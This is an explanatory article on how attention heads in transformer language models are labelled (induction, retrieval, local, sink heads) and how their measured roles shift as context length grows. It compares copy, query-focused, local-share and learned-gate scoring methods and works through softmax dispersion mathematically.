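# How attention heads change role as context grows in language models, and what this means for interpretation

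## What is an attention head, and what is meant by its role?

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token in a text from the tokens before it. Tokens are words, parts of words, punctuation marks and line breaks. Most large language models are transformers, a design introduced for machine translation in *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017). A transformer is a stack of layers, each with several attention heads working in parallel. An attention head moves information from earlier tokens to the current one. The other main component of a layer, a feed-forward network, processes each token position on its own. The 2017 design had eight heads per layer. Llama-3.1-8B, a mid-sized open model from Meta, has 32 layers of 32 heads, or 1,024 heads in all.

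Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to reverse-engineer the computations inside a trained network, and they give many of these heads labels. One head copies names, another attends to the previous token, and another appears to do nothing. The survey *Attention Heads of Large Language Models* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) collected more than thirty such labels. Each label is a claim about the head's role, meaning what the head does for the model's output, and researchers use these claims to build larger explanations of model behaviour. If a head's role depends on how much text precedes the current token, an explanation that is correct for a short prompt can be wrong for a long one.

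### How a head computes its output

At every token position the model keeps a vector, a long list of numbers that serves as its running state. From this vector a head computes three shorter ones by multiplying with learned matrices $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$: a query, a key and a value. The head then takes the dot product of the current token's query with the key of every token so far, itself included. The dot product is large when the two vectors point the same way. For current token $i$ and source token $j$, with $d$ the length of the query and key vectors:

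$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{\ell \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_\ell/\sqrt{d})}, \qquad r_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j$$

The left-hand expression is the softmax, which turns any set of scores into positive weights that sum to 1. For example, scores of 2, 0 and 0 become weights of about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. The right-hand expression is the head's result, a weighted average of the values. The sums stop at $i$ because a mask blocks all later tokens. Vaswani and colleagues write this calculation for all positions at once as $\mathrm{softmax}(QK^\top/\sqrt{d_k})V$. They divide by $\sqrt{d_k}$ because dot products of long vectors tend to be large, and they suspected that large scores leave almost no gradient for training.

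A head's attention weights must sum to 1, so it cannot attend to nothing. This leads to attention sinks, which are tokens that receive a lot of weight without carrying much content. Every token added to the text also takes some share of the total, however small, so attention spreads out in long contexts. This spreading is called dispersion.

The head multiplies its result by a fourth matrix, $W_O$, and adds the product to the running state at position $i$. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this state the residual stream. It is the sum of the token's initial vector and everything the layers so far have added. Heads in the same layer add their contributions independently, and later layers read from the total.

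### Reading and writing are separate

Elhage and colleagues rearrange the formula so that a head falls into two halves. If $x_j$ is the running state at position $j$, the head's contribution at position $i$ is

$$h_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

The matrices $W_Q$ and $W_K$ affect the head's output only through the weights $a_{ij}$, so they determine where the head reads. The product $W_O W_V$ determines what the head writes from the tokens it reads. Elhage and colleagues call these the QK circuit and the OV circuit. To show how cleanly the two can be separated, they suggest a thought experiment in which one runs the model, saves all the attention weights, and runs it again with those weights frozen. In the simplified models they study, which have only attention layers, the second run is a linear function of the tokens.

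An attention map shows only the weights $a_{ij}$ that a head gives to each earlier token for each current token. Two heads with identical maps can have opposite effects. A head that attends strongly to a word often makes that word more likely to come next, but some heads perform copy suppression, which *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) describes as lowering the prediction of a token that has already appeared in the context.

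The attention map can also mislead because, after the first layer, $x_j$ contains both token $j$ and whatever earlier heads added at that position. A head that attends to a comma or a line break may therefore be retrieving information about a whole sentence.

### How position enters

Apart from the mask, the formula above does not depend on word order. Many current open models add this information with rotary position encoding, which splits each query and key into pairs of coordinates and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. Only the difference between the query's and key's angles affects their dot product, so the score becomes $q_i^\top R^{\,j-i} k_j$, which depends on the content of the two tokens and the distance between them. The pairs rotate at different speeds, from 1 radian per token down to about $1/\theta$ radians per token, where the base $\theta$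 is 10,000 by default and 500,000 in Llama 3.

In *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?*, Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024) examined how Gemma 7B, an open model from Google, uses these speeds. The fast pairs change too much from one token to the next to carry meaning reliably, but they mark exact distances well, and a few heads use them for that. Gemma uses the slow pairs far more. Barbero and colleagues suspect that these carry content, because a query and a key that match still match when they are a few hundred tokens apart. Over a long text, though, the slow pairs also rotate substantially. With a base of 10,000, the slowest pair rotates about a tenth of a radian in 1,000 tokens and about 10 radians, more than one and a half full circles, in 100,000. Barbero and colleagues prove that such content channels cannot stay robust over long contexts. Raising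 the base to 500,000 reduces the slowest pair's rotation over 100,000 tokens to about 0.2 radians.

They also dispute the common belief that rotary encoding makes attention fade with distance. Attention does fade when all queries and keys are the same constant vector, but not when they are random. So a longer text does not by itself push a head towards nearby tokens, at least not through rotary encoding.

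### The common labels

A previous-token head puts nearly all its weight on the token just before the current one, whatever that token is. Gemma 7B has one in its first layer. Barbero and colleagues show how rotary encoding makes this possible. The fast-rotating pairs of dimensions in the query and key line up at a distance of one token, so every other position gets less weight.

An induction head continues a repeated sequence. Given "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it attends to the "sat" that followed the first "cat" and makes "sat" more likely to come next. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines an induction head by two properties on a repeated string of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one (prefix matching), and its output must raise the probability of the token it attends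 to (copying). It also needs a previous-token head in an earlier layer. In the example, the previous-token head adds the information that "cat" came before to the position of "sat", and the induction head finds "sat" by matching the current "cat" with that information.

Local heads attend mostly to nearby tokens and the first few tokens of the text. *Unveiling Simplicities of Attention* (Donhauser, Arnal and colleagues, 2025) uses a window of 128 tokens, the first 16 and the latest 112. At the end of a 10,000-token prompt, a head is local if most of its attention weight falls on those 128 tokens, and long-context otherwise.

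In a sink-dominated head, one token (the sink), usually the first, receives most of the attention weight. *Surgery* (2026) shows an example from Llama3-8B-Instruct, the first head of layer 32, alongside the first head of layer 1, where the sink is weak. Researchers disagree about what a sink is for. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) contrasts the view that a sink gives the head a null position to attend to when no token is relevant with the view that the model uses it to store information for later. The attention weights alone don't show whether the head is idle, as in the first account, or active, as in the second.

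A retrieval head attends to relevant tokens far back in the context and helps bring them into the answer. In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) planted one sentence in a long, unrelated text, recommending a sandwich in Dolores Park on a sunny day as the best thing to do in San Francisco. They asked the model for the best thing to do in the city. When the model outputs "sandwich", a retrieval head puts its largest attention weight on "sandwich" in the planted sentence. Head 19 in layer 16 of Llama 2 7B does this consistently.

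Aggregation heads retrieve information that a gather head has already collected. *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids* (2026) gives the example of a question about scallops and a list with one pair per line, such as "scallops:50". A gather head first moves the content of each line into the newline token at its end. The aggregation head then attends to the newlines, picks out the one that matches the question and extracts the 50. Bick, Xing and Gu (2025), in *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models*, found such a pair in Llama-3.1-8B on multiple-choice questions. Head 22 of layer 16 gathers, and head 24 of layer 17 aggregates, appearing on an attention map as a head that attends to line breaks.

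The labels overlap. A previous-token head is local by definition. A head that attends heavily to the first token also counts as local under Donhauser and colleagues' definition, because their window includes that token. Wu and colleagues regard retrieval heads as closely related to induction heads, since both copy. Bick and colleagues object to crediting individual heads with retrieval, arguing that a gather head and an aggregation head perform it together. Some apparent role changes may therefore only be switches from one label to another that already applied.

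### Testing what a head does

The sandwich question is an example of the needle test, in which the model must find one planted fact (the needle) in a long, unrelated text (the haystack). The researchers check that the model cannot answer from prior knowledge, so a correct answer has to come from the planted sentence. They vary the length of the haystack and the depth of the needle. Wu and colleagues used 20 lengths between 1,000 and 50,000 tokens and ten depths at each.

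Ablation means switching off a head, or replacing its output, to see what the model loses. When Wu and colleagues masked the 20 strongest retrieval heads of a Llama 2 7B model extended to 80,000 tokens, it scored 63.6 on the needle-in-a-haystack test, compared with 94.7 when they masked 20 random heads. With its retrieval heads masked, the model still wrote fluent English even when it answered wrongly. Bick and colleagues report a larger drop in a reduced version of Llama-3.1-8B. They pruned the model to its first 18 layers and kept only one head in each of the last two of those layers. Disabling a single gather or aggregation head then cut accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across 57 subjects, from 66% to 25%, the level of random guessing. The full model is probably less fragile, because the pruning had removed neighbouring heads that might have taken over.

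Activation patching replaces a head's output on one prompt with its output on an altered prompt. Suppose a prompt mentions John and Mary and ends with John buying flowers for someone, so that a competent model continues with "Mary". The researcher runs the model on a version with another name in Mary's place, saves one head's output, and inserts it into the run on the original prompt. If "Mary" becomes less likely, that head was carrying information about the name. Zheng and colleagues distinguish the total effect of such a swap from its direct effect and its indirect effect, which passes through later parts of the model.

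### Three meanings of "role", and three of "role change"

A head's "role" can mean where it looks, what it writes, or what the model loses without it, and published definitions differ in which of these they use. Donhauser and colleagues base their local label on attention weights alone, so it describes only where a head looks. Olsson and colleagues require both a particular attention pattern and a particular effect on the output. Bick and colleagues identify their heads by the damage caused by removing them.

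These can give different results for the same head. Elhage and colleagues point out that a head may put no weight on a token because another head already handles it, and Zheng and colleagues list "backup" heads among the known types. Ablating a useful head that has a backup can therefore reduce the model's performance very little. The loss also depends on the task. Disabling either of the two heads that Bick and colleagues isolated left the pruned model's average on knowledge benchmarks unchanged at about 39%, so neither head would appear to have a role if judged by those benchmarks alone.

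"Role change" is just as ambiguous. A head's matrices are fixed once training ends, so the head applies the same function at token 100,000 as at token 100, but to different input. A change across prompt lengths means that the same head behaves differently when more text precedes the same question. A change across queries happens within a single prompt. Donhauser and colleagues observe that some heads attend to nearby text for nearly every token, while others switch between nearby and distant text from one token to the next. Generating an answer produces a new query at each step, and *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (2026) argues that earlier work on fixed circuits does not fully explain these step-by-step changes. A change through training differs from both because further training on long texts alters the matrices themselves.

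These are easy to confuse. Comparing a base model on a short prompt with its long-context version on a long prompt changes the length, the weights and quite possibly the query. Attributing a difference to length requires keeping the model and the final question fixed and varying only how much text comes before the question.

The question has become pressing because most of the labels come from short prompts. Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning, the improvement in prediction as a text goes on, by comparing predictions of the 50th and 500th tokens in contexts of 512 tokens. The John and Mary example is one sentence long. *A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) traces the growth of context lengths from 4,000 tokens to 128,000, then to 1 million and even 10 million. A million tokens is about 2,000 times the length of the prompts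 Olsson and colleagues used. Researchers who did use long prompts, as Wu and colleagues did in their needle tests, often averaged a head's score over all lengths. That average cannot show whether a head that retrieves at 1,000 tokens still does so at 50,000.

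## How are heads sorted into roles?

To label heads, researchers choose an input text, compute a score for each head on that text, and set a cut-off that turns the score into a label. Published methods differ on all three choices, so the term "retrieval head" covers different sets of heads in different papers. Some researchers label heads to explain how a model finds information in a long text, while others do it to save memory by identifying which heads don't need distant tokens.

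### The copy score

Wu and colleagues find retrieval heads by counting copied tokens in the needle test. They call the result a retrieval score, but "copy score" describes it more exactly. The model writes its answer one token at a time. A head copies a token $w$ if $w$ occurs in the needle, and if the position with the head's largest attention weight lies inside the needle and also holds $w$. With $g_h$ for the needle tokens that head $h$ copies and $k$ for the needle:

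$$\text{copy score}(h) = \frac{|g_h|}{|k|}$$

Dividing by the needle's length puts short and long needles on the same scale. A head that copies nine tokens of a ten-token needle scores 0.9.

Wu and colleagues ran three sets of test questions at every length and depth of the needle test, for about 600 tests per model. They averaged each head's score over all the tests and counted it as a retrieval head if its average exceeded 0.1. They concluded that retrieval heads are universal and sparse, since every model they tested from the Llama 2, Mistral, Yi and Qwen families had some, and they made up a similar share of the heads in each. They put that share at under 5%, although their detailed results range from about 3% to 6%.

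The share of heads counted as copying heads depends on the cut-off score. Between 27% and 55% of heads copied a needle token at least once, but fewer than 1% scored above 0.5. The finding that a small minority of heads does most of the copying therefore looks solid, but the 5% figure results from setting the cut-off at 0.1.

The average also doesn't show whether a head's score depends on length. The 20 lengths are evenly spaced from 1,000 to 50,000 tokens, so the three shortest are roughly 1,000, 3,600 and 6,200. Suppose one head copies the whole needle at those three lengths and nothing at the other 17, while another copies 15% of the needle at every length. Both average 0.15 and both pass, although the first stops copying somewhere above 6,000 tokens. Wu and colleagues report that the scores settle after a few samples and that detection with 100 needles gives the same result as with ten,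 but both checks concern the average rather than the scores at each length.

In addition to the average, Wu and colleagues report each head's activation frequency, the share of tests in which it copies at least one needle token. Twelve heads in the Llama 2 7B model extended to 80,000 tokens have an activation frequency of 1, as do 36 in Yi-6B-200K. Since the tests cover all 20 lengths, these heads copy at least some of the needle at every length, though they may copy less at some lengths than at others.

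A head can score above 0 only when the model outputs a needle token. If the model answers wrongly at 50,000 tokens, every head may score 0 on that test, including a head that still attends to the needle. A head's copy score can therefore fall as context grows because another part of the model failed.

Because the score counts only the most-attended token, a head with a strong attention sink gets no credit for the needle, even if all its remaining weight falls there. An aggregation head would also get no credit, because the line break it attends to is not the token the model outputs. Wu and colleagues found that their retrieval heads are also active when the model paraphrases, so these heads do more than copy. But the score would still miss heads that retrieve without copying.

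### The query-focused score

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, object to the copy score for this reason. They also doubt that a synthetic needle test resembles the way models retrieve information in practice. Their alternative adds up the attention that runs from the question to the relevant passage. For a question $q$ and the set of relevant passages $D^*$:

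$$\text{query-focused score}(h) = \frac{1}{|q|}\sum_{i \in q}\ \sum_{j \in D^*} a_{ij}$$

Here $a_{ij}$ is the attention weight from question token $i$ to passage token $j$. Zhang and colleagues average the score over a small set of realistic examples, such as 70 questions from LongMemEval, a test of chat assistants' long-term memory, or 128 from Natural Questions, a question-answering dataset. Each example needs a label marking the relevant passage but no written answer, because the model generates nothing. The score therefore does not depend on whether the model would answer correctly.

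There is no fixed cut-off for assigning heads to a role. Zhang and colleagues rank the heads and keep the top 16 in models with fewer than 10 billion parameters and the top 32 in a model with 70 billion, which is between 1% and 2% of all heads. Because a rank cut-off always selects a preset number of heads, it can show which heads rank highest at a given context length, but not whether a model has fewer retrieval heads at 100,000 tokens than at 10,000.

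The two scores select quite different heads. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the top 32 heads by each score have only 8 in common, and the top 64 have 32 in common. The Jaccard index (shared heads divided by all heads in either set) is 0.14 for the top 32 and 0.33 for the top 64. This overlap is well above chance, since two random sets of 32 out of 1,024 heads would share one head on average. But it is well below the overlap between repeated runs of the query-focused score. When Zhang and colleagues ran that score on three separate samples of 128 questions, the top-64 sets shared 51 to 53 heads, a Jaccard index of roughly 0.7. Sampling noise is therefore unlikely to explain most of the disagreement between the two scores.

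The gain could come from the formula or from the more realistic texts, and Zhang and colleagues tested both. They used the selected heads' attention to rank documents on BEIR, a set of search benchmarks. Heads chosen by the copy score reached 43.4 on its ranking measure. Applying the query-focused formula to needle tests raised this to 46.8, and replacing those tests with Natural Questions raised it to 47.5, so most of the gain on BEIR came from the formula. On LongMemEval, the two changes contributed about equally. The share of relevant passages found rose from 81.5% to 83.4% with the new formula, then to 85.6% with realistic data.

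Zhang and colleagues also report that masking the top 32 query-focused heads damages needle retrieval more than masking the 32 heads with the highest copy scores. *DySCO* (2026), a method that rescales attention while the model writes, uses the query-focused heads because they generalise well across domains and long-context reasoning tasks.

Summing attention also has weaknesses. A head that spreads its weight evenly over a 10,000-token text gives a 500-token passage a score of 0.05, whatever the question. When Zhang and colleagues use the selected heads to rank passages, they correct for such biases by subtracting the score each passage gets when "N/A" replaces the question. Their formula for selecting the heads has no such correction. The score also requires someone to mark the relevant passage, which is harder when the answer draws on an entire document.

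### The local share

Donhauser and colleagues don't measure whether a head attends to the right passage. They ask only how much of its attention stays close to the current token or at the start of the text. With $\mathcal{I}$ for their 128-token window and $i$ for the current token:

$$\text{local share}_i(h) = \sum_{j \in \mathcal{I}} a_{ij}$$

A head is local for a query token if its local share for that token is at least 0.6, and long-context otherwise. The label applies only to that query, and Donhauser and colleagues call this kind of rule query-adaptive. A static rule gives each head one label for all queries. To build static labels, they count how often each head is local on a set of prompts, then permanently label the most frequently local heads, up to a chosen percentage, as local.

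Because the window is fixed, this label can change with the length of the text even when the head's behavior doesn't. In a prompt of up to 128 tokens, the window contains every token, so every head has a local share of 1. In a longer text of $T$ tokens, a head that always attends evenly to all tokens has a local share of $128/T$. This share falls below 0.6 at 214 tokens, where the label switches from local to long-context.

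The local share also doesn't show whether the distant attention is useful. That attention could fall on the sentence that answers the question or on tokens that don't help answer it.

### One attention row, three labels

In a hypothetical example, a 10,000-token prompt contains the sandwich recommendation as a 20-token needle in the middle. The prompt ends "The best thing to do in San Francisco is to eat a", and the model correctly outputs "sandwich". One head distributes its attention from the final "a" as follows.

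| Where the attention falls | Weight |
|---|---|
| First token of the text | 0.45 |
| Other 127 tokens in the local window | 0.17 |
| "sandwich" in the needle | 0.05 |
| Other 19 tokens of the needle | 0.25 |
| All other distant tokens | 0.08 |

The first token receives the largest weight, so the head does not copy "sandwich". If the same happens at the other answer tokens, the head's copy score is 0 and it is not a retrieval head.

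The needle as a whole receives 0.30 of the attention. If attention were spread evenly over all 10,000 tokens, the needle's 20 tokens would receive only 0.002, so this head gives the needle 150 times as much. If the other question tokens have similar rows, the head's query-focused score is 0.30. Whether it counts as a query-focused retrieval head depends on the other heads' scores, but it would probably rank near the top and qualify.

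The head's local share is 0.45 plus 0.17, or 0.62, just over the threshold, so the head is local. Moving 0.03 of its weight from the first token to the distant text would reduce the local share to 0.59 and make the head long-context, without affecting either of the other labels. Saying that the head "became" long-context would be correct by definition, but the change in its attention would be very small.

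### Sorting heads to save memory

Two methods from 2024 sorted heads to save memory. While a language model generates text, it stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens in a KV cache to avoid recomputing them. The cache grows with every token. For Llama-3-8B, a million tokens need at least 137 GB, more than an 80 GB graphics processor can hold. If a head hardly uses distant tokens, an engineer can delete those tokens from its cache.

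*RazorAttention* (Tang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) tests how heads respond to repetition, using a repeated string of random tokens, for example 2,500 tokens repeated four times. Random tokens share almost no meaning, so strong attention to an earlier repetition must come from matching the tokens themselves. An echo head attends to an earlier copy of the current token, whereas an induction head attends to the token after that copy. *RazorAttention* measures how much attention each head gives to these two positions, then keeps full caches for the 14% of heads with the highest induction scores and the 1% with the highest echo scores. For the remaining heads, it stores the first four tokens, at least 4,000 recent ones, and a single "compensation token" that averages the keys and values of all the deleted tokens.

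Even without the compensation token, shortening the other heads' caches reduced performance only slightly. On one question-answering test, the score fell from 46.9% to 45.5%, but it fell to 40.7% when random heads were protected instead.

An induction head in this test and a high-scoring head in the needle test both attend to the earlier occurrence of the token about to be output. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) distinguishes them by what triggers this attention. An induction head relies on a repeated token, whereas a retrieval head copies a passage because the question requires it. The random-token probe has no question, so it can miss a head that finds text by meaning. It also uses one fixed length, so it doesn't measure how scores change in longer texts.

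Tang and colleagues sort heads without a test text in models that encode position with ALiBi, which lowers attention scores in proportion to distance. They use each head's weights to derive a distance beyond which its attention to any token must be negligible, and they classify heads with a long reach as retrieval heads. Rotary encoding has no such penalty, so sorting heads in models that use it requires a test text.

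Xiao, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *DuoAttention*, set attention weights aside and measured what happens when a head loses access to distant tokens. By their definition, retrieval heads "significantly alter model outputs when restricted to recent tokens and attention sinks". They call the other heads streaming heads. To tell them apart, they compute each head's output with full attention and again with attention restricted to the first 128 and latest 256 tokens. A gate $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 mixes the two:

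$$\text{output} = \alpha \cdot \text{full} + (1-\alpha)\cdot \text{restricted}$$

All gates start at 1, and the model's weights stay frozen. The training texts are books with ten random 32-word passkeys inserted, which the model has to repeat at the end. Training minimizes the squared difference between the final states of the gated and original models, computed only on the passkey tokens, plus a penalty of 0.05 times the sum of all the gates. A gate therefore stays high only if restricting the head would change the model's output enough to outweigh the penalty.

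Xiao and colleagues then choose what share of heads should keep full attention and set the threshold accordingly. They used 25% for a Llama 2 7B model and 50% for a Llama 3 8B model. These shares reflect the memory budget more than the number of heads that retrieve, and they are not comparable with Wu and colleagues' 5%. Part of the difference between the two models is probably due to their design. In Llama 3 8B, four heads share each set of keys and values, so they also share a gate, and if one head needs distant tokens, all four must keep them.

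Xiao and colleagues criticise labels based on attention alone for ignoring the values a head reads and the effect on the final output. In their tests on a Mistral 7B model, gates were much better than attention measurements at identifying the heads needed to recover a passkey from a 30,000-word text. Both methods selected heads using the same passkey data, but the gates had been trained to preserve the model's performance on that task, which favours them in the comparison.

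The gates have the same limitation with length as the copy score. Training texts range from 1,000 tokens to the model's maximum, but each gate gets one value for all of them. A head that the model needs only at 100,000 tokens could get a similar value to one that it needs a little at every length.

### What followed

Gates are still used in *Competing Learning in Hybrid Architectures* (2026), which trained 12 gates on each of two small models. It used their values only to rank the heads, restricting those with the lowest values first. It calls the restricted heads "masked", although they still attend to the first 128 and latest 256 tokens. Wu and colleagues use "masked" for heads that are switched off, which is a much harsher test.

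Other researchers changed the training text or the categories. *Cache Me If You Can* (2025) learns head types from books and code repositories, arguing that real tasks may demand more than the simple recall passkeys require. Xiao and colleagues had chosen passkeys because nearby words can predict most tokens in natural text, which leaves little signal about distant ones. *ZigzagAttention* (2025) notes that mixing retrieval and streaming heads in the same layer can slow the model down, so there is a reason to label all heads in a layer alike that is based on speed rather than on what the heads do. *CateKV* (2026) reports that DuoAttention's accuracy drops noticeably when fewer than 30% of heads keep full attention. It proposes separating heads by whether their attention stays similar from one query to the next, since a head can have a stable pattern without being local.

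Labels can also change meaning when researchers reuse a method. *LKV* (2026) compared memory-saving techniques on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. For Llama, it used the gates published with DuoAttention. No published gates existed for Qwen, so the paper classified that model's heads from their attention on random text samples. It reports the results for both models as DuoAttention, but the Qwen labels come from the kind of measurement that Xiao and colleagues had argued against.

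In *BOSCH*, Ghaddar, Kobyzev and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest of these comparisons, on four Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 30 billion parameters. They restricted different sets of heads to a window of 1,024 tokens, without retraining, and measured needle accuracy. For the 8B model with half its heads restricted, accuracy fell from 99.1% to 82.4% when they chose the heads by RazorAttention's method, and to 75.9% with a method based on Donhauser and colleagues' criterion. *BOSCH*'s own method, which searches for a combination of heads that can be restricted together, kept accuracy at 90.3%. Methods that performed similarly tended to select similar, but not identical, sets of heads.

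The search also showed that a head's tolerance of restriction can vary. Of the heads that Ghaddar and colleagues chose when restricting a quarter of the model, 26% to 30% were missing from the set they chose when restricting half. None would be missing if both sets came from a single ranking, and about half would be if the larger set were random. Some of this turnover may come from the search, which tries only a small fraction of the possible combinations. Ghaddar and colleagues attribute it to interactions between heads, because restricting one head can change how the others behave. A head may be safe to restrict only while another head still has access to the distant text.

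The table sets out what each method measures and what it can miss.

| Method | What it measures | Input | Cut-off | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy score (Wu and colleagues) | Top token: whether the most-attended token is the needle token being output | Needle tests, 1,000 to 50,000 tokens | Average above 0.1 | Retrieval without copying; heads with a strong sink |
| Query-focused score (Zhang and colleagues) | Attention mass from the question to the relevant passage | 70 or 128 realistic questions | Top 16 or 32 heads | Changes in the number of retrieval heads; bias towards long passages |
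| Local share (Donhauser and colleagues) | Attention mass on the first 16 and latest 112 tokens | Any text, one query at a time | At least 0.6 is local | Whether distant attention is useful; local text versus sink |
| Echo and induction scores (Tang and colleagues) | Attention mass on an earlier copy of the current token, or on the token after it | Random tokens repeated four times | Top 1% and top 14% | Retrieval by meaning |
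| Learned gate (Xiao and colleagues) | Tolerance of restriction: how much the output changes without distant tokens | Ten passkeys in a long text, 1,000 tokens to the model's maximum | Share chosen to fit the memory budget | Differences between heads that share a gate; what the head does with distant text |

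## What does a longer context do to attention weights?

Four of the five methods in the table above start from a head's attention weights, which depend on how many tokens share them. Adding text therefore changes all of a head's weights, even if every earlier token keeps the same score. Much of this change comes from normalizing the weights over more tokens, which can move a head across a cut-off without any change in how the head scores tokens.

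### How added tokens shrink every weight

Suppose that a head attends over $n$ tokens and that all its scores lie between $-B$ and $B$. A token's weight is its exponentiated score divided by the sum of all $n$ exponentiated scores. The numerator is at most $e^{B}$, and each of the $n$ terms in the sum is at least $e^{-B}$, so

$$a_j \le \frac{e^{B}}{n\,e^{-B}} = \frac{e^{2B}}{n}$$

Swapping the two extremes gives a lower limit of $e^{-2B}/n$ on each weight. If $B$ is fixed, every weight stays within a constant factor of the even share $1/n$, and doubling the text length halves both limits.

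Entropy expresses the same thing for the head as a whole. It is $H = -\sum_j a_j \ln a_j$, which is 0 when one token takes all the weight and $\ln n$ when all tokens share it equally. $H$ is a weighted average of the terms $-\ln a_j$, and the smallest of these belongs to the largest weight. An average can't be smaller than its smallest term, so

$$H \ge -\ln\left(\max_j a_j\right) \ge \ln n - 2B$$

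Dispersion therefore means, in exact terms, that the entropy stays within $2B$ of its maximum, however long the text becomes. Only the distance between the lowest and highest score matters, because adding the same constant to every score does not change the softmax weights. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, call this distance the spread and derive the same limits on the weights from it.

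Their main theorem is that the scores in a transformer have fixed limits. A finite vocabulary supplies only finitely many starting vectors. A feed-forward network is a continuous function, so it maps a closed, bounded region of vectors to another such region. An attention layer outputs weighted averages, which can't leave the region spanned by the values that go into them. So the running states at every layer stay in a region whose size does not depend on the text length $n$. The same is true of the queries and keys, so their dot products have a fixed minimum and maximum. The argument still holds with rotary encoding, because rotating a vector doesn't change its length. So for any small positive number, there is a text length beyond which every attention weight is below it.

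The theorem assumes fixed trained weights, a finite vocabulary, continuous layers and a softmax with a fixed temperature above zero. The temperature divides all the scores before the softmax, and a lower temperature gives sharper attention. The theorem also assumes that the head attends to the whole text, so it doesn't apply to a head restricted to the latest 1,000 tokens, whose $n$ never exceeds 1,000.

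### What the limit implies at real lengths

The theorem proves that such a length exists, but that length may be far beyond any text a model will process. Attention weights can't exceed 1, so the upper bound $e^{2B}/n$ adds no information until $n$ exceeds $e^{2B}$.

Veličković and colleagues measured the spread in two Gemma models on a code file of about 4,000 tokens. The average across heads was 5.7 in Gemma 2B and 5.8 in Gemma 7B, but values ranged from 2.3 to 14.8 in the smaller model and from 0.1 to 32.7 in the larger. At 4,000 tokens, a head with a spread of 5.7 can't give any token more than about 7% of its attention weight, so its attention must already be dispersed. For a head with a spread of 14.8, the limit doesn't constrain the weights until the text reaches about 2.6 million tokens, and for one with a spread of 32.7, over 100 trillion.

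The theorem therefore allows heads at the top of the range to keep nearly all their weight on one token at any length in use today. These heads may also matter most for retrieval, since picking one token out of thousands takes a large difference in scores. The measured spreads also come from a single text. A longer text may contain tokens with more extreme scores, and further training can change the scores. The only way to find out whether a particular head disperses between 8,000 and 128,000 tokens is to measure it.

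Veličković and colleagues also showed dispersion in a very small model. They trained a single attention head to find the largest item in a set of up to 16, then tested it on larger sets drawn from the same distribution. At 16 items, its attention fell cleanly on the largest one and its accuracy was 98.6%. Accuracy was still 94.3% at 64 items but dropped to 53.8% at 1,024 and 12.4% at 16,384, as the attention weights approached an even spread. They also found dispersion in Gemma 2B, where they tracked the entropy of the first layer's heads on a prompt asking for the maximum of a list. The small model makes the mechanism easy to see, but it is a severe test because training on at most 16 items does not require the head to learn a larger gap between the right item and the rest.

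### A needle that stays on top

The effect on labels is easiest to see in a made-up needle test. Suppose that one needle token scores 8 higher than every other token, and that all the other tokens score the same. The needle's weight among $n$ tokens is

$$a_{\text{needle}} = \frac{e^{8}}{e^{8} + n - 1}$$

A second useful number is the effective length, which Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *AdaRoPE*, use to describe how many tokens a head in effect attends to. They borrow it from statistics, where it measures how many equally weighted samples a set of unequal ones is worth:

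$$\text{effective length} = \frac{1}{\sum_j a_j^2}$$

The reciprocal of the sum of squared attention weights equals 1 when one token takes all the weight and $n$ when all $n$ tokens share it equally. If one token's score before the softmax is 8 higher than the others' and the others are all equal, it equals $(e^{8}+n-1)^2/(e^{16}+n-1)$.

| Context length | Needle's weight | Effective length | Score gap needed for a weight of one half |
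|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.75 | 1.8 | 6.9 |
| 8,000 | 0.27 | 13.6 | 9.0 |
| 128,000 | 0.023 | about 1,900 | 11.8 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.003 | about 102,000 | 13.8 |

The head scores the tokens the same way in every row. The needle always gets $e^8$, or nearly 3,000, times as much weight as any other single token, so it remains the most-attended token. A label based on the top token, like the copy score, gives the same result at a million tokens as at 1,000, but any label based on the amount of attention changes. Between 1,000 and 128,000 tokens, the needle's weight falls to a 33rd of its former value. Its contribution to the query-focused score shrinks by the same factor, as does its value vector's contribution to the head's output. Whether the needle can still affect the answer depends on what later layers do with that smaller contribution to the output.

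The last column shows the score gap needed to prevent this. The needle holds half the weight when its exponentiated score equals the sum of all the other exponentiated scores, which requires a gap of $\ln(n-1)$. Each doubling of the text adds about 0.7 to the required gap. That increase is small, but a trained head cannot produce it unless its queries or keys happen to change with length.

Effective length can be small even when a head spreads most of its weight widely. At 8,000 tokens it is 13.6, although 73% of the weight is spread over 7,999 background tokens. Squaring makes small weights add almost nothing to the sum, so a few large weights dominate the measure. If a head gives half its weight to a sink, its effective length can't exceed 4, however widely it spreads the other half.

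Real backgrounds are also uneven, and a longer text is more likely to contain a token that scores as high as the needle. The needle would then lose its place as top token, and the copy score would fall as well. A researcher could trace these changes to that particular token. In the made-up example, no background token scores as high as the needle, which loses weight only because the number of background tokens grows.

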